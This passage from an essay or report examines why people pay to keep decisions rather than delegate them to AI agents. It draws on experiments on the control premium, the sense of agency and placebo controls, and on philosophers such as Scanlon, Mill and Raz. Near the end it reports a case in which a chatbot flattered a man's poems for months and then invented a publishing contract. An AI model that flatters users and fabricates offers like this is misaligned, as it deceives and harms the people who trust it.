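Participants delegated about 29 per cent of the choices, whereas somebody who wanted only the money would have delegated half. They refused the advisor nearly half the time when it was worth more than their own guess, and accepted it only about 5 per cent of the time when it was worth less. Their chance of delegating reached 50 per cent only when an advisor was worth £3.15 more than their own guess. Such an advisor was worth £8.15, about the same as one that was right 90 per cent of the time and charged £1.

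Some of the £3.15 came from overconfidence, since participants thought they were right 56.7 per cent of the time. Adjusting for each person's own estimate of their accuracy left a premium of £2.50. The premium was no smaller when participants were trying to avoid losing £10, although one might expect people to want somebody else to take the blame for a loss.

A premium of £2.50 is half of what a guess was worth, much more than in the other experiments, and there are reasons to doubt the figure. Participants had spent 120 rounds looking for a rule, and they estimated their accuracy only once, at the end. Someone who thought she was right 57 per cent of the time overall might have felt sure about a particular pair of shapes, and refusing the advisor on that pair would then have made sense to her. Participants also lost little by refusing, because the final payment was an average over ten rounds,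 and a participant's bad delegation decisions cost about 70 pence in all.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also describe an experiment by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, in which people could bet that either they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. Given what they believed about both, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time and gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings. Freundt and colleagues found a smaller premium than this experiment or the one in Zurich did, and think this is because their method excludes more of the other motives. If so, the best available estimate of the premium for choice alone is around 5 per cent, at least when the alternative is a stranger.

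### What people are paying for

Even an accurate measure of what people give up for control doesn't show why they give it up. Overconfidence can't explain the result with equally good lotteries, because skill couldn't affect the outcome, but it probably matters more in ordinary work. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes an image task in which people could have done better than under any other arrangement by passing the right images to an AI. They passed it the wrong ones, even when they were trying hard to delegate well, because they misjudged which images were difficult. A radiologist who keeps a scan that the software would read better may be mistaken about her own ability and have no wish to give up accuracy for control.

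Bartling and colleagues found that principals put less value on deciding, beyond its results, when their interests clashed more strongly with the agent's. Some people might value deciding because they enjoy power over others, but one would then expect the opposite pattern, since a principal has more to impose when the two players want different things. The researchers suggest that people are more comfortable making decisions that also suit somebody else. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, choosing gave nobody any power over another person's earnings, and the average participant still paid to choose.

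A better explanation is that people dislike having somebody else interfere. Freundt and colleagues ran their experiment again with 195 people who could delegate to a coin toss instead of a stranger. The average premium fell from 67 points to 33. Among the 97 most consistent participants it was 15 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Much of the premium may therefore come from wanting to keep other people out of the decision.

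The remaining premium could come from self-reliance, the wish to owe a result to oneself. But self-reliance doesn't seem to mean that people want to do everything themselves. Bartling and colleagues asked their principals what they would pay to roll the dice that settled their earnings. Rolling the dice would have involved the principals without letting them decide anything, and 91 per cent would pay nothing for it.

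Freundt and colleagues also mention that some people may like leaving a choice to chance and others may dislike it. In two earlier studies, 29 and 40 per cent of people were willing to pay to have a choice made at random. The people who paid a stranger to choose may have treated the stranger's choice as a coin toss. Those who paid to choose for themselves may have disliked the randomness, though this would not explain why they disliked the stranger more than the coin.

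Whether Ruth would let software pick her flight depends on which of these explanations applies to her. If she mainly dislikes other people's interference, she might happily let software do it even if she would not let her mother. If she wants to find the flight herself, she will not want either of them to pick it.

### Human and machine delegates

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on algorithms even when the algorithms do better than humans. Many studies have found it, but a study can't show that people refuse an algorithm because it is an algorithm unless it also shows that they would have accepted a person in its place.

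In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) made that comparison in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They separately measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of AI may largely be a wish to keep the decision. If they are right, customers might still want to choose their own flights even after a company has made its agent more trustworthy.

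This fits the result with the coin, and together they suggest that people resent a machine's decisions less than a person's. But the participants in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' study knew that their advisors were algorithms and still refused many good advisors, so people do not give up decisions freely even when no other person would make them.

People may give up the final decision if the benefit is large enough. In the first of three experiments in *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), 211 people in Britain imagined choosing between an algorithm and a human expert to invest part of their income. Each offered a return of 3 or 21 per cent, and either left the final decision to the investor or took the money from their account automatically. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, not reliably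 different from the midpoint of 4.

The size of the return affected people's answers far more than control did. The algorithm's return accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in answers, and whether it left people the final say accounted for 1.4 per cent. The figures for the human expert were 20 and 2 per cent. These percentages depend on the returns offered, so they don't show that people hardly care about control. Few people would turn down seven times the return to keep a veto, but more might do so if the choice were between 9 and 10 per cent. The investments in this experiment were also imaginary, although the second experiment gave people a real £1 to invest.

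Experience also changes how willing people are to delegate. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments in which people played cooperation games either themselves or through an AI. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. Most of the experiments that found a control premium gave people no such feedback. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants, for example, never saw how their delegated choices turned out. Ruth will see whether the agent's flights are good, so she may become more willing to delegate after a year of good ones.

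Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, let 243 people use a language model while trading coloured chips in groups of three. In one game the model was an Advisor, which proposed a trade that the player could accept, change or ignore. In another it was a Coach, which commented on the player's own proposal, and in a third it was a Delegate, which traded on the player's behalf. The model was equally capable in all three. 44 per cent of the players preferred the Advisor and 19 per cent the Delegate, but total earnings rose significantly only in groups that had the Delegate. Players with the Advisor often ignored its proposals or made them worse.

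Much of the benefit of delegating went to other people, so the difference in earnings should not all be counted as a control premium. Players who were not using the model earned 21.6 per cent more when somebody else in their group delegated, because they received better offers. The evidence that delegating raised a player's own earnings was weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it only suggestive. A player who preferred the Advisor may therefore have reduced her group's earnings without giving up much money herself.

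Many people seem to want something between doing a task themselves and handing it over completely. An Advisor gives them a veto and the power to make changes, and people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust it even slightly.

### Decisions people would rather not make

People sometimes delegate because they don't want to be responsible. The American parents who had to decide about their newborns' life support felt worse afterwards than the French parents whose doctors decided. Smaller decisions can be unpleasant too, so Ruth might let the agent choose which of two friends gets her spare concert ticket, and then tell the other friend that the agent chose.

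Delegating a decision can help people avoid blame. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who delegated a selfish decision were punished less than people who made it themselves. It also describes evidence that people are punished less for a bad outcome if they delegated the task to a machine rather than a person. An AI agent could therefore be particularly convenient for somebody who wants to avoid blame.

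Hüholt and Szech tested whether people use AI in this way. Participants chose between two donations, a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven, and the experimenters actually made the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could also delegate the decision, some to another participant and others to an AI. In a first study of 800 people, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to the person. In a larger study in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

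The larger study also varied whether the donation was real. If people delegate to avoid responsibility, they should delegate more when the donation is real. Delegation to the AI did rise, from 25.9 per cent for imaginary donations to 29.7 per cent for real ones, but delegation to a person fell from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. People who could delegate to the AI also rated its abilities higher when the donation was real, at 2.81 out of 5 instead of 2.63. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people convince themselves that the AI is competent so that they have a respectable reason to hand over the decision.

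That is plausible, but the change in ratings was small, and there is a more innocent explanation. When real children are affected, people may think harder about who would decide best, and some may sincerely conclude that the AI would. The reasons people gave in the first study could mean either that they trusted the AI more or that they found it a better excuse. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44 per cent said it would make a better decision, and 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent mentioned a better decision and 44 per cent mentioned responsibility.

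Delegating cost nothing in these studies, so they do not measure how much people would pay to avoid a moral decision. Even with an AI available, more than 70 per cent of people decided for themselves. But the results make it hard to treat the control premium as a fixed trait. The same person could pay to choose her own flight and be relieved to let a machine decide which child to help. In the larger study, 16.8 per cent of those who found the decision very easy delegated it, compared with 41 per cent of those who found it very difficult.

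### From small stakes to large ones

The amounts in these experiments are tiny. In Freundt and colleagues' online experiment, ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average person gave up less than seven pence to choose. People may pay a few pence to choose but be unwilling to pay a large sum.

Some evidence suggests that the premium grows with the stakes. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payments in their Zurich games, the value that principals put on deciding roughly doubled too. In the game described earlier, this raised the prize for a successful project from about 13 francs to about 26. Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment with students in a Swiss laboratory, where each point was worth more, and found an average premium of 43 points, which was not reliably different from the one online. That was worth only about 22 centimes, and the median student would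 pay nothing. Both experiments involved small sums, so they give little guidance on decisions about a house or a pension. At 5 per cent, Ruth would pay €10 to choose a €200 flight, which is believable, and €5,000 to manage €100,000 of savings herself, which she might hesitate to pay.

Evidence from larger decisions is harder to interpret. Bartling and colleagues mention studies in which entrepreneurs and scientists accepted lower earnings for work that gave them more independence. These people gave up far more than a few francs, but they may also have liked the work itself or overestimated how well they would do. Freundt and colleagues object to assuming that whatever remains unexplained in such studies reflects a preference for autonomy.

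The experiments also leave out one of the main reasons to use an AI agent, which is to save time and effort. Choosing between two lotteries takes a few seconds, so delegating the choice saves very little, whereas Ruth's agent might save her an evening of comparing fares. She could have a control premium of €10 and still delegate the flight booking if the evening is worth more to her than that. A positive premium therefore does not predict that people will refuse to delegate.

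Finally, each experiment measured what people would pay for one more choice, and most participants presumably already made plenty of choices in their own lives. Freundt and colleagues point out that people may value choice less the more of it they have, as they do with other goods. If so, Ruth might readily hand over her first few decisions but want much more to keep the later ones. No one in these experiments had already handed over most of their decisions, so the results do not show what she would pay to keep the last few.

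## Feeling in control and being in control

The people in these experiments knew what they were paying for, because the experimenters told them whose choice would count. In ordinary life it can be harder to tell. By 2004, New York had switched off most of its pedestrian crossing buttons because computers now controlled the traffic signals, as Luo (2004) reported in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*. A pedestrian who presses one of these buttons and then sees the signal change may well think the button did it. Popular Science's *3 buttons that don’t actually do anything* gives a city official's estimate that about 100 out of 1,000 still work. According to CBS News, the head of the American lift industry's trade association told reporters that working door-close buttons had also disappeared, after a 1990 law required doors to stay open long enough for people with crutches or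 wheelchairs.

People can also have control without feeling it. Suppose a family sets its thermostat to 19 degrees in October and forgets about it. The setting determines how warm the house is all winter, and anyone could change it in seconds, but nobody feels that they are controlling the temperature. Similarly, if Ruth once told her agent never to spend more than €300 without asking, the limit works even when she isn't thinking about it. But if she had never learned that she could set a limit, she would lack the knowledge that effective control requires.

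### Measuring the sense of agency

The easiest way to measure someone's sense of agency is to ask how far they caused or controlled what happened. But people may work out the answer from what they know about the situation, without having felt anything at the time. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported in 2002. When people choose to press a key and a tone follows, the two seem closer together in time than they are. Haggard and colleagues found that when the movement was involuntary, the interval seemed longer than it was.

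Suppose a tone comes 400 milliseconds after Ruth presses a key, and she estimates the gap at 330. When she hears two tones 400 milliseconds apart without doing anything, she estimates 390. The binding effect is the difference between her two estimates:

390 − 330 = 60 milliseconds.

The second estimate is necessary because she might simply be bad at judging short intervals.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used both measures to study automation. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change its heading whenever another aircraft got in the way. With the least automation, they chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the next level the system chose the heading, and at the level after that it also set the heading, so they only pressed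 the button. With full automation they only watched. A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and they estimated how long the message had taken to appear.

The more the system did, the longer the delay seemed and the less people said they had caused the manoeuvre. In three of the four versions, they pressed the same button and judged the delay that followed, and only their part in the earlier steps differed. People who approve a system's decision therefore seem to feel less responsible for the result than people who make the decision themselves, although the result depends on the button press in both cases.

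The experiment was small, and automation had no reliable effect on time estimates at the shortest delay, three-quarters of a second. Berberian and colleagues also report a strong correlation between the two measures, averaging −0.84. But they calculated it for each person across the four versions, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate in that way, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

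*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports three later experiments in which people again rated their agency lower when more was automated. They rated it higher when the automation was more reliable. A reliable autopilot doesn't necessarily leave a pilot more to decide, so people may partly judge their control by how well things are going. If so, Ruth could feel most in control of her affairs when her agent is doing well without her.

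### What binding measures

Binding may not measure the sense of agency. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues used virtual reality to compare pressing a button with watching a virtual hand press it. The interval between the press and the tone seemed equally short in both cases, although people had no intention to act when they only watched. The researchers concluded that two events seem closer together in time when the brain takes one to be the cause of the other, whoever performs the action.

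Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that a real difference had been hidden because people who are unsure how long something lasted give estimates that drift towards the average of what they have recently experienced. To reduce this drift, they presented intervals of the same length together. Their 26 participants estimated 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button themselves and 335 when they watched the virtual hand. But the researchers also found stronger binding for people's own actions when they mixed the lengths, as the original experiment had, so drift cannot fully explain the disagreement.

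Even if intention strengthens binding, binding may be a poor guide to how much agency people feel. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, found that people with stronger binding did not report more agency. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, binding was largely the same whether people worked with a human or a computer, which suggests that it depends mainly on how predictable the result of an action is. This dispute does not affect the self-ratings in the aircraft experiment, which are enough to show that people felt less in control as the system did more.

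Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied something closer to giving an agent an instruction. In their second experiment, 50 people pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. In some rounds people picked the direction with the arrow keys. In others they could only press the space bar, and the computer picked at random. People mostly said, correctly, that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction and that they hadn't when the computer had. But their time estimates were much the same in both kinds of round, so binding did not distinguish a person's own choice from the computer's random one.

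Didion and colleagues also conclude that people had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's spoken response but not over the ghost's movement. The evidence is weaker here, because the study had no baseline in which people estimated the same intervals without giving an instruction. *The sense of agency in near and far space* warns that an error in estimating time can't be counted as a binding effect without such a comparison. Didion and colleagues also recommend that systems encourage people to think about what their instructions caused. This advice doesn't depend on binding, and the ghost game suggests that people who think about what they caused can judge it fairly well.

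### The illusion of control

One famous claim is that people misjudge how much control they have. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) argued that features of skilled tasks, such as choice and competition, make people overconfident about matters of pure chance. In one study, office workers entered a lottery, half with a ticket they chose and half with one they were given. When the experimenter later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Langer concluded that people who had chosen a ticket thought it more likely to win.

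Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) give two other reasons why people might want more money for a ticket they chose. The tickets had different pictures or letters, so people may have liked the ones they chose, and they may have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket if they had picked it. Even asking people about their chances can be misleading. Suppose a few people believe that the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If they can choose, they all take it and say that they have a good chance. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only a third of them get it. The choosers will be more optimistic on average, although choosing has not changed what anyone believes about the tickets.

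In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski and colleagues found almost no sign that choosing between identical options made people feel luckier. In one, people bet an average of 21 cents on a number whether they had chosen it or not. In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people, who estimated the chances that a dollar was in each of three boxes. Although they knew the chances were equal, 22.0 per cent of those who had chosen a box and 22.2 per cent of those who had received one at random gave unequal estimates. People with superstitious beliefs, such as faith in horoscopes, were more likely to make this mistake.

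People may therefore value having chosen without believing that it improves their luck, which fits their willingness to pay for a choice between equally good lotteries. The pedestrian in New York, by contrast, believes that the button works. She has reasoned sensibly from false information, since the sign above the button has instructions to push it and wait, and the signal always changes eventually.

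### Algorithms that people can adjust

A little control can make people much more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. People chose the model considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the adjustments they were allowed to make made little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think that the model forecast better than they did.

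*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people, who predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The participants knew that the model was wrong by about 80 bicycles on average. Among participants who could not change the model's predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to use it, compared with 73.9 per cent among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles.

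Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other information. The graphs explained how the model worked but didn't let participants do anything about it. They made no significant difference, as 63.9 per cent of participants who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, so they may not have studied them closely.

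An adjustment of fifty bicycles is more than token control when the average hour has 190 rentals, so the result doesn't show that people will accept an algorithm if it gives them only a token amount. People may also have wanted to adjust the model to correct its mistakes. Someone who cares only about accuracy should prefer a model she can adjust, since she can always leave its prediction alone. That explanation fits less well with the earlier finding that people cared so little about how much they could adjust, because a tight limit should have put them off if they had mainly wanted to correct large errors.

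People who could move the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had an average error of 109.5, compared with 128.3 for those who could not change them, mainly because more people in the first group used the model. A third group saw every prediction and could change it freely. Their changes made the predictions worse on average, with an error of 100 when they could have come close to 80 by changing nothing. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions, so some people probably corrected real mistakes.

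In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) gave people the same sort of choice in a competitive market. Two sellers offered identical goods to 60 simulated buyers, who bought from whichever was cheaper and would pay no more than 4. If both charged 4, each sold 30 units and earned 120. The algorithm had learned to charge 4 as long as the other seller did, and to drop its price to 1 after any undercutting. A seller who undercut it by charging 3 would sell all 60 units and earn 180, but only 30 in the next round if both then charged 1. That makes 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for keeping the price at 4.

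On average, 53 per cent of participants used the algorithm when they had to let it set every price in a game, and 82 per cent did so when they could override it in each round. By the last of five games, the average market price was about 3.1 among people who had no algorithm. It was 2.7 where sellers could hand over pricing completely and 2.2 where they could override the algorithm. Normann and colleagues attribute the low prices partly to sellers who overrode or undercut it. The override persuaded people to adopt the algorithm and then let them undo the cooperation that made it profitable. (The buyers, had they been real, would have been delighted.)

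### Control that exists on paper

The sellers really could change their prices. In other cases, a person officially has the final say but can't realistically use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who supervise industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask people to watch for rare failures, although people cannot pay close attention for long to a screen where almost nothing happens. When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out what the machine has been doing and take over with skills she rarely practises.

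Bainbridge thought that even an attentive operator might be unable to check a machine's decisions. If the machine has the job because it can consider more information than a person, or consider it faster, the person has no good way to tell whether it is right. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases suggesting that operators may be unable to find a solution and retake control when equipment fails. Ruth faces a milder form of this problem when her agent reads 600 pages about two pension funds and recommends one. She can refuse, but she would have to read much of that material to know whether she should.

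Research on people who review algorithms mostly supports Bainbridge's pessimism. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but that their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. Participants were least likely to step in when a recommendation was furthest from the truth, which is when a reviewer would be most useful. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

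Professionals, like untrained laboratory volunteers, can do badly as reviewers. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about bail. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, so human review can work. It probably has the best chance when reviewers know something relevant that the system does not. Ruth, for example, may know little about pension funds, but she knows that she is about to leave her job.

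These results are evidence against relying on review to prevent errors, but they do not show that the reviewers lacked control. A judge who overrides an algorithm and makes things worse has still changed the outcome, unlike a supervisor who signs whatever appears on the screen, and the judge may have understood how to change it. To tell whether reviewers use their control sensibly, we need to know when and why they override a system, not just how often.

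### Supplying the feeling alone

If people like feeling in control and often use real control badly, a designer might decide to give them only the feeling. Ruth's agent could have a slider that appears to set how cautious it is with her money but has no effect. She would feel involved, and the agent would keep making better decisions than she would.

The argument for dead buttons is that feeling in control is good for people. Mental Floss' *Do 'Close Door' Buttons in Elevators Actually Do Anything?* quotes Langer as saying that "perceived control is very important" because it reduces stress. David Glass and Jerome Singer found some support for this around 1970. They played loud bursts of noise to people who were working and gave some of them a button that would supposedly stop it. People who had the button and never pressed it did better on later tasks than people without one. A dead button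 would presumably have helped them just as much, since they never pressed it.

The evidence from software is less encouraging. *The illusion of control* (2018), which shares its title with Langer's paper, reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, even if the settings did nothing. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* and found a much smaller effect, which they consider another argument against such settings. Klusowski and colleagues also let some people choose between four chocolates that were secretly identical. These people enjoyed their chocolate about as much as people who had no choice (average ratings of 7.11 and 7.00 out of 9). A choice that changes nothing may therefore help people endure an unpleasant noise without making something pleasant more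 enjoyable.

Even a large benefit would not answer the objection that the designer is deceiving people. Ruth would rely on the slider, so if she moved it to "very cautious" before a month when she expected to be short of money, she would not take precautions she might otherwise have taken, such as moving her savings to another account. She might also blame herself for a loss, which would benefit the company that made the agent. The people in the ghost game accepted that they had caused a result when they had given a specific instruction, and a slider that appears to accept specific instructions would encourage Ruth to do the same.

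A dead door-close button in a lift seems harmless because little depends on it, and Popular Science notes that some dead buttons are just left over from earlier systems. But a setting that is supposed to protect someone's money or privacy could not be excused in the same way if it did nothing. Designers can also make people feel more in control without deceiving them. A crossing button that lights up when it has registered a press makes people more aware of control they actually have, and so would a monthly note telling Ruth which purchases her €300 limit had stopped.

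The welfare argument also depends on people not finding out that a control is fake. Some New Yorkers who suspected that the crossing buttons were dead pressed them anyway, out of habit or on the off chance, but they are unlikely to have felt very powerful. Discovering one dead control also gives people a reason to doubt others. Most door-close buttons in Britain do work, according to Mental Floss, but a visitor who has learned about American lifts might not bother to press one, and would wait a few seconds longer. If Ruth found out that the slider was fake, she would have no good reason to trust the button that stops a payment, and she might not press it when she needed it.

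## Philosophical reasons for wanting to decide

A slider that does nothing would deceive Ruth, but an agent could take over without deceiving her. Its maker could show her that it chooses better than she does and ask her to let it choose. Experiments alone cannot settle whether she has good reason to refuse.

In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes three kinds of reason for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice.

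### Scanlon's three reasons

The most obvious reason for wanting to decide is instrumental. If Scanlon orders from the menu himself, he will probably get a dinner he likes. But this depends on how well he would choose and whether someone else could choose better. He may order badly if he is drunk or eager to show off his French, and in an exotic restaurant he might eat better if his more sophisticated friends ordered for him. Similarly, an AI agent that knew every dish Ruth had ever left unfinished could order better for her than she would herself.

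A choice can also have what Scanlon calls demonstrative value, because its result expresses something about the person who chose. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to like one she picked. His present shows that he spent time on it, remembered her tastes and had the imagination to find it. He also wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better. Ruth's agent could write her speech for her sister's wedding, and it might be funnier, but the jokes wouldn't be Ruth's own.

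Choices have symbolic value when people are normally expected to make them for themselves, because having someone else make them can suggest incompetence. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if he eats a worse one, to avoid revealing how little he knows about food. Suppose Ruth's father is 78, and his bank lets younger customers pick their own investments but has software pick his. The software may earn him more money, but he still has reason to resent that the bank apparently thinks he is incompetent.

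Scanlon does not claim that these are the only reasons, and he points out that people can also have reasons not to choose. He would rather not decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because others could take either decision as a sign of how he weighs loyalty against merit.

### The perfect delegate

An agent that chooses for Ruth could be perfect in two ways. A copying agent always picks what she would have picked. An improving agent sometimes picks something else, and she later agrees that its choice was better.

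Ruth's instrumental reason for choosing is that the results will suit her better if they depend on her choice than if they depend on anyone else's. With the copying agent this is false, since she would get the same results without spending an evening on them. With the improving agent, she does worse by choosing. The instrumental reason therefore weakens as machines improve. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* gives a strong form of the argument for deferring: if a system could handle moral uncertainty better than people can, refusing to defer to it would start to look like negligence. This is hard to answer when the results affect others, as when a doctor harms her patients by overruling better software because she likes deciding.

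One reply is that Ruth does not know that her agent is perfect. She can only go by its record, and keeping the power to choose protects her if the record is misleading. But this protection is worth less as the record gets longer, and she can keep the power without using it in the meantime.

A better reply is that a person's later agreement may not show that the agent chose well. Suppose the agent accepts a job in Toronto for a woman who, five years later, has friends there and is glad she went. She might have been just as glad to have stayed if it had turned the job down. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what people value, so people cannot fully assess them beforehand. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of a "Choice Engine",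 which would correct for people's biases and steer them away from choices they would regret. Regret is a reasonable test for car insurance, because owning a policy rarely changes what a person wants from it, but a much worse test for a career, which can change what the person values.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises a problem that appears only when many people defer to AI. People discover what is true partly by trying different things and adapting, and AI that nudged everybody could suppress this. John Stuart Mill defended "experiments of living" for a similar reason in *On Liberty* (1859). A perfect AI agent would not need these experiments, but real agents learn from what people have tried.

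The demonstrative reason still partly applies when an agent chooses. Suppose the copying agent buys Ruth's sister the same blue bowl Ruth would have bought. The bowl reflects Ruth's taste in a sense, because the agent would have bought something else if her taste had been different. But it does not show that she remembered her sister's kitchen or gave up a Saturday to look for a present, because she did neither. If the improving agent buys something she would never have thought of, the present may not reflect her taste either.

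Few choices seem to be like this. Hardly anyone expresses herself through her choice of electricity tariff, and Ruth could keep the presents and speeches while handing over almost everything else. But Scanlon feels even more strongly about choosing his career, where to work and how to live, so the few may include the most important choices. People also can't easily tell which choices matter to somebody else. A father who cuts his daughter's sandwiches into a different shape every morning might rather let an automated system manage his pension than let it make the sandwiches.

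Whether the symbolic reason still applies depends on how the agent came to make the choice. In *Value of choice*, a paper on medical ethics, Walker argues that the symbolic value lies in having the opportunity to choose, whether or not one uses it. A patient who asks his doctor or daughter to decide is not insulted. But a hospital demeans an older patient if it lets younger people refuse a beneficial treatment but not her. It also fails to give patients a real opportunity if it respects only the choices their doctors agree with. On this view, Ruth has nothing to resent because she handed over her savings herself, but her father has a complaint even if the bank's software is perfect.

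His complaint depends on convention, though. Employees do not feel demeaned when the payroll office works out their tax, because it does this for everyone. If the bank gave all its customers the same software, Ruth's father would no longer stand out. Walker can accept this, since he thinks denying a choice sends a demeaning message only in some contexts. The objection seems right to me, but it holds only if everyone delegates. If the bank's directors went on choosing their own investments, customers could still ask why the directors did not trust them to do the same.

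The software may be unable to demean anybody. Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) discusses Niko Kolodny's view that a person can be inferior only to another natural person. If Kolodny is right, the insult to Ruth's father comes from the people who decided he should have the software.

### Being the author of one's life

Some philosophers think deciding matters because of the kind of life it makes possible. In a passage that Isocracy reproduces, Isaiah Berlin described the wish to be one's own master as a wish to be "deciding, not being decided for".

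Mill considered a case close to the perfect delegate. He accepted that other people might guide a man safely along a good path without his ever choosing it, but asked what "his comparative worth as a human being" would then be. Mill thought that people exercise judgement and self-control only by making choices, and that these faculties improve with use, as muscles do. The copying agent would get Ruth the same results but leave her faculties unused. However, this argument does not require her to make any particular choice, since she could exercise her judgement at work and let the agent manage her savings.

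Mill's question about worth also doesn't settle whether Ruth would be better off. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall distinguishes autonomy as a part of well-being from autonomy as an ideal of excellence, which might make a life more admirable without making it better for the person living it. Ruth could agree that a woman who ran all her own affairs would be more admirable and still prefer an easier life.

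Joseph Raz connects autonomy to well-being more directly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that people in modern societies can do well only if they are autonomous, because these societies expect them to choose their own work, partners and homes. He describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Autonomy requires the mental abilities to plan, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To show why the options matter, Raz imagines a man who is stuck in a pit with enough food and can decide only things like when to sleep and when to scratch his ear. Ruth would be in a similar position, though a more comfortable one, if the agent made all her large decisions and left her only small ones, such as what to have for breakfast.

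Raz bases this argument on how modern societies work, so it could also lose its force if nearly everyone delegated and people could do well without deciding much. Raz adds that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. If he is right, Ruth would lose nothing of value by having the improving agent step in only when she was about to choose something bad, provided it did not coerce or manipulate her. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that his claim is too strong. Most people would include some of their bad decisions in explaining how they became who they are, and might not want an agent to have prevented all of them.

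Two recent papers defend the premise that people's aims should be their own. Buijsman and colleagues (2025) apply it to particular areas of skill, such as a profession. They hold that autonomy in such an area consists of being able to make informed judgements and forming genuine values about the work. A teacher whose software marks every essay exactly as she would have may never work out whether originality matters more to her than accuracy, because she never marks one herself. The software would then have no view of hers to copy when that question came up. People form some of their values by choosing, so an agent cannot make all their choices for them and still rely on their values.

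Ji argues that AI can also weaken people's authorship while leaving every decision to them. In one real case, a chatbot spent months praising the poems of a security guard in Guangdong. It then invented a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and told him where to go to sign it. Nobody met him there, and he took more than five hundred pages of printed chats to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation.

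The chatbot's lies make this case easier to judge than most. An honest agent that ranked careers for Ruth could also lead her to want one of them without asking what else she might want. Parents and teachers influence people in this way too, so influence alone cannot be the problem. Ji's test is whether people can still understand, question and revise the future they are heading for. An agent could help Ruth do that, so the argument is against some ways of building agents, not all delegation.

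### Hard choices

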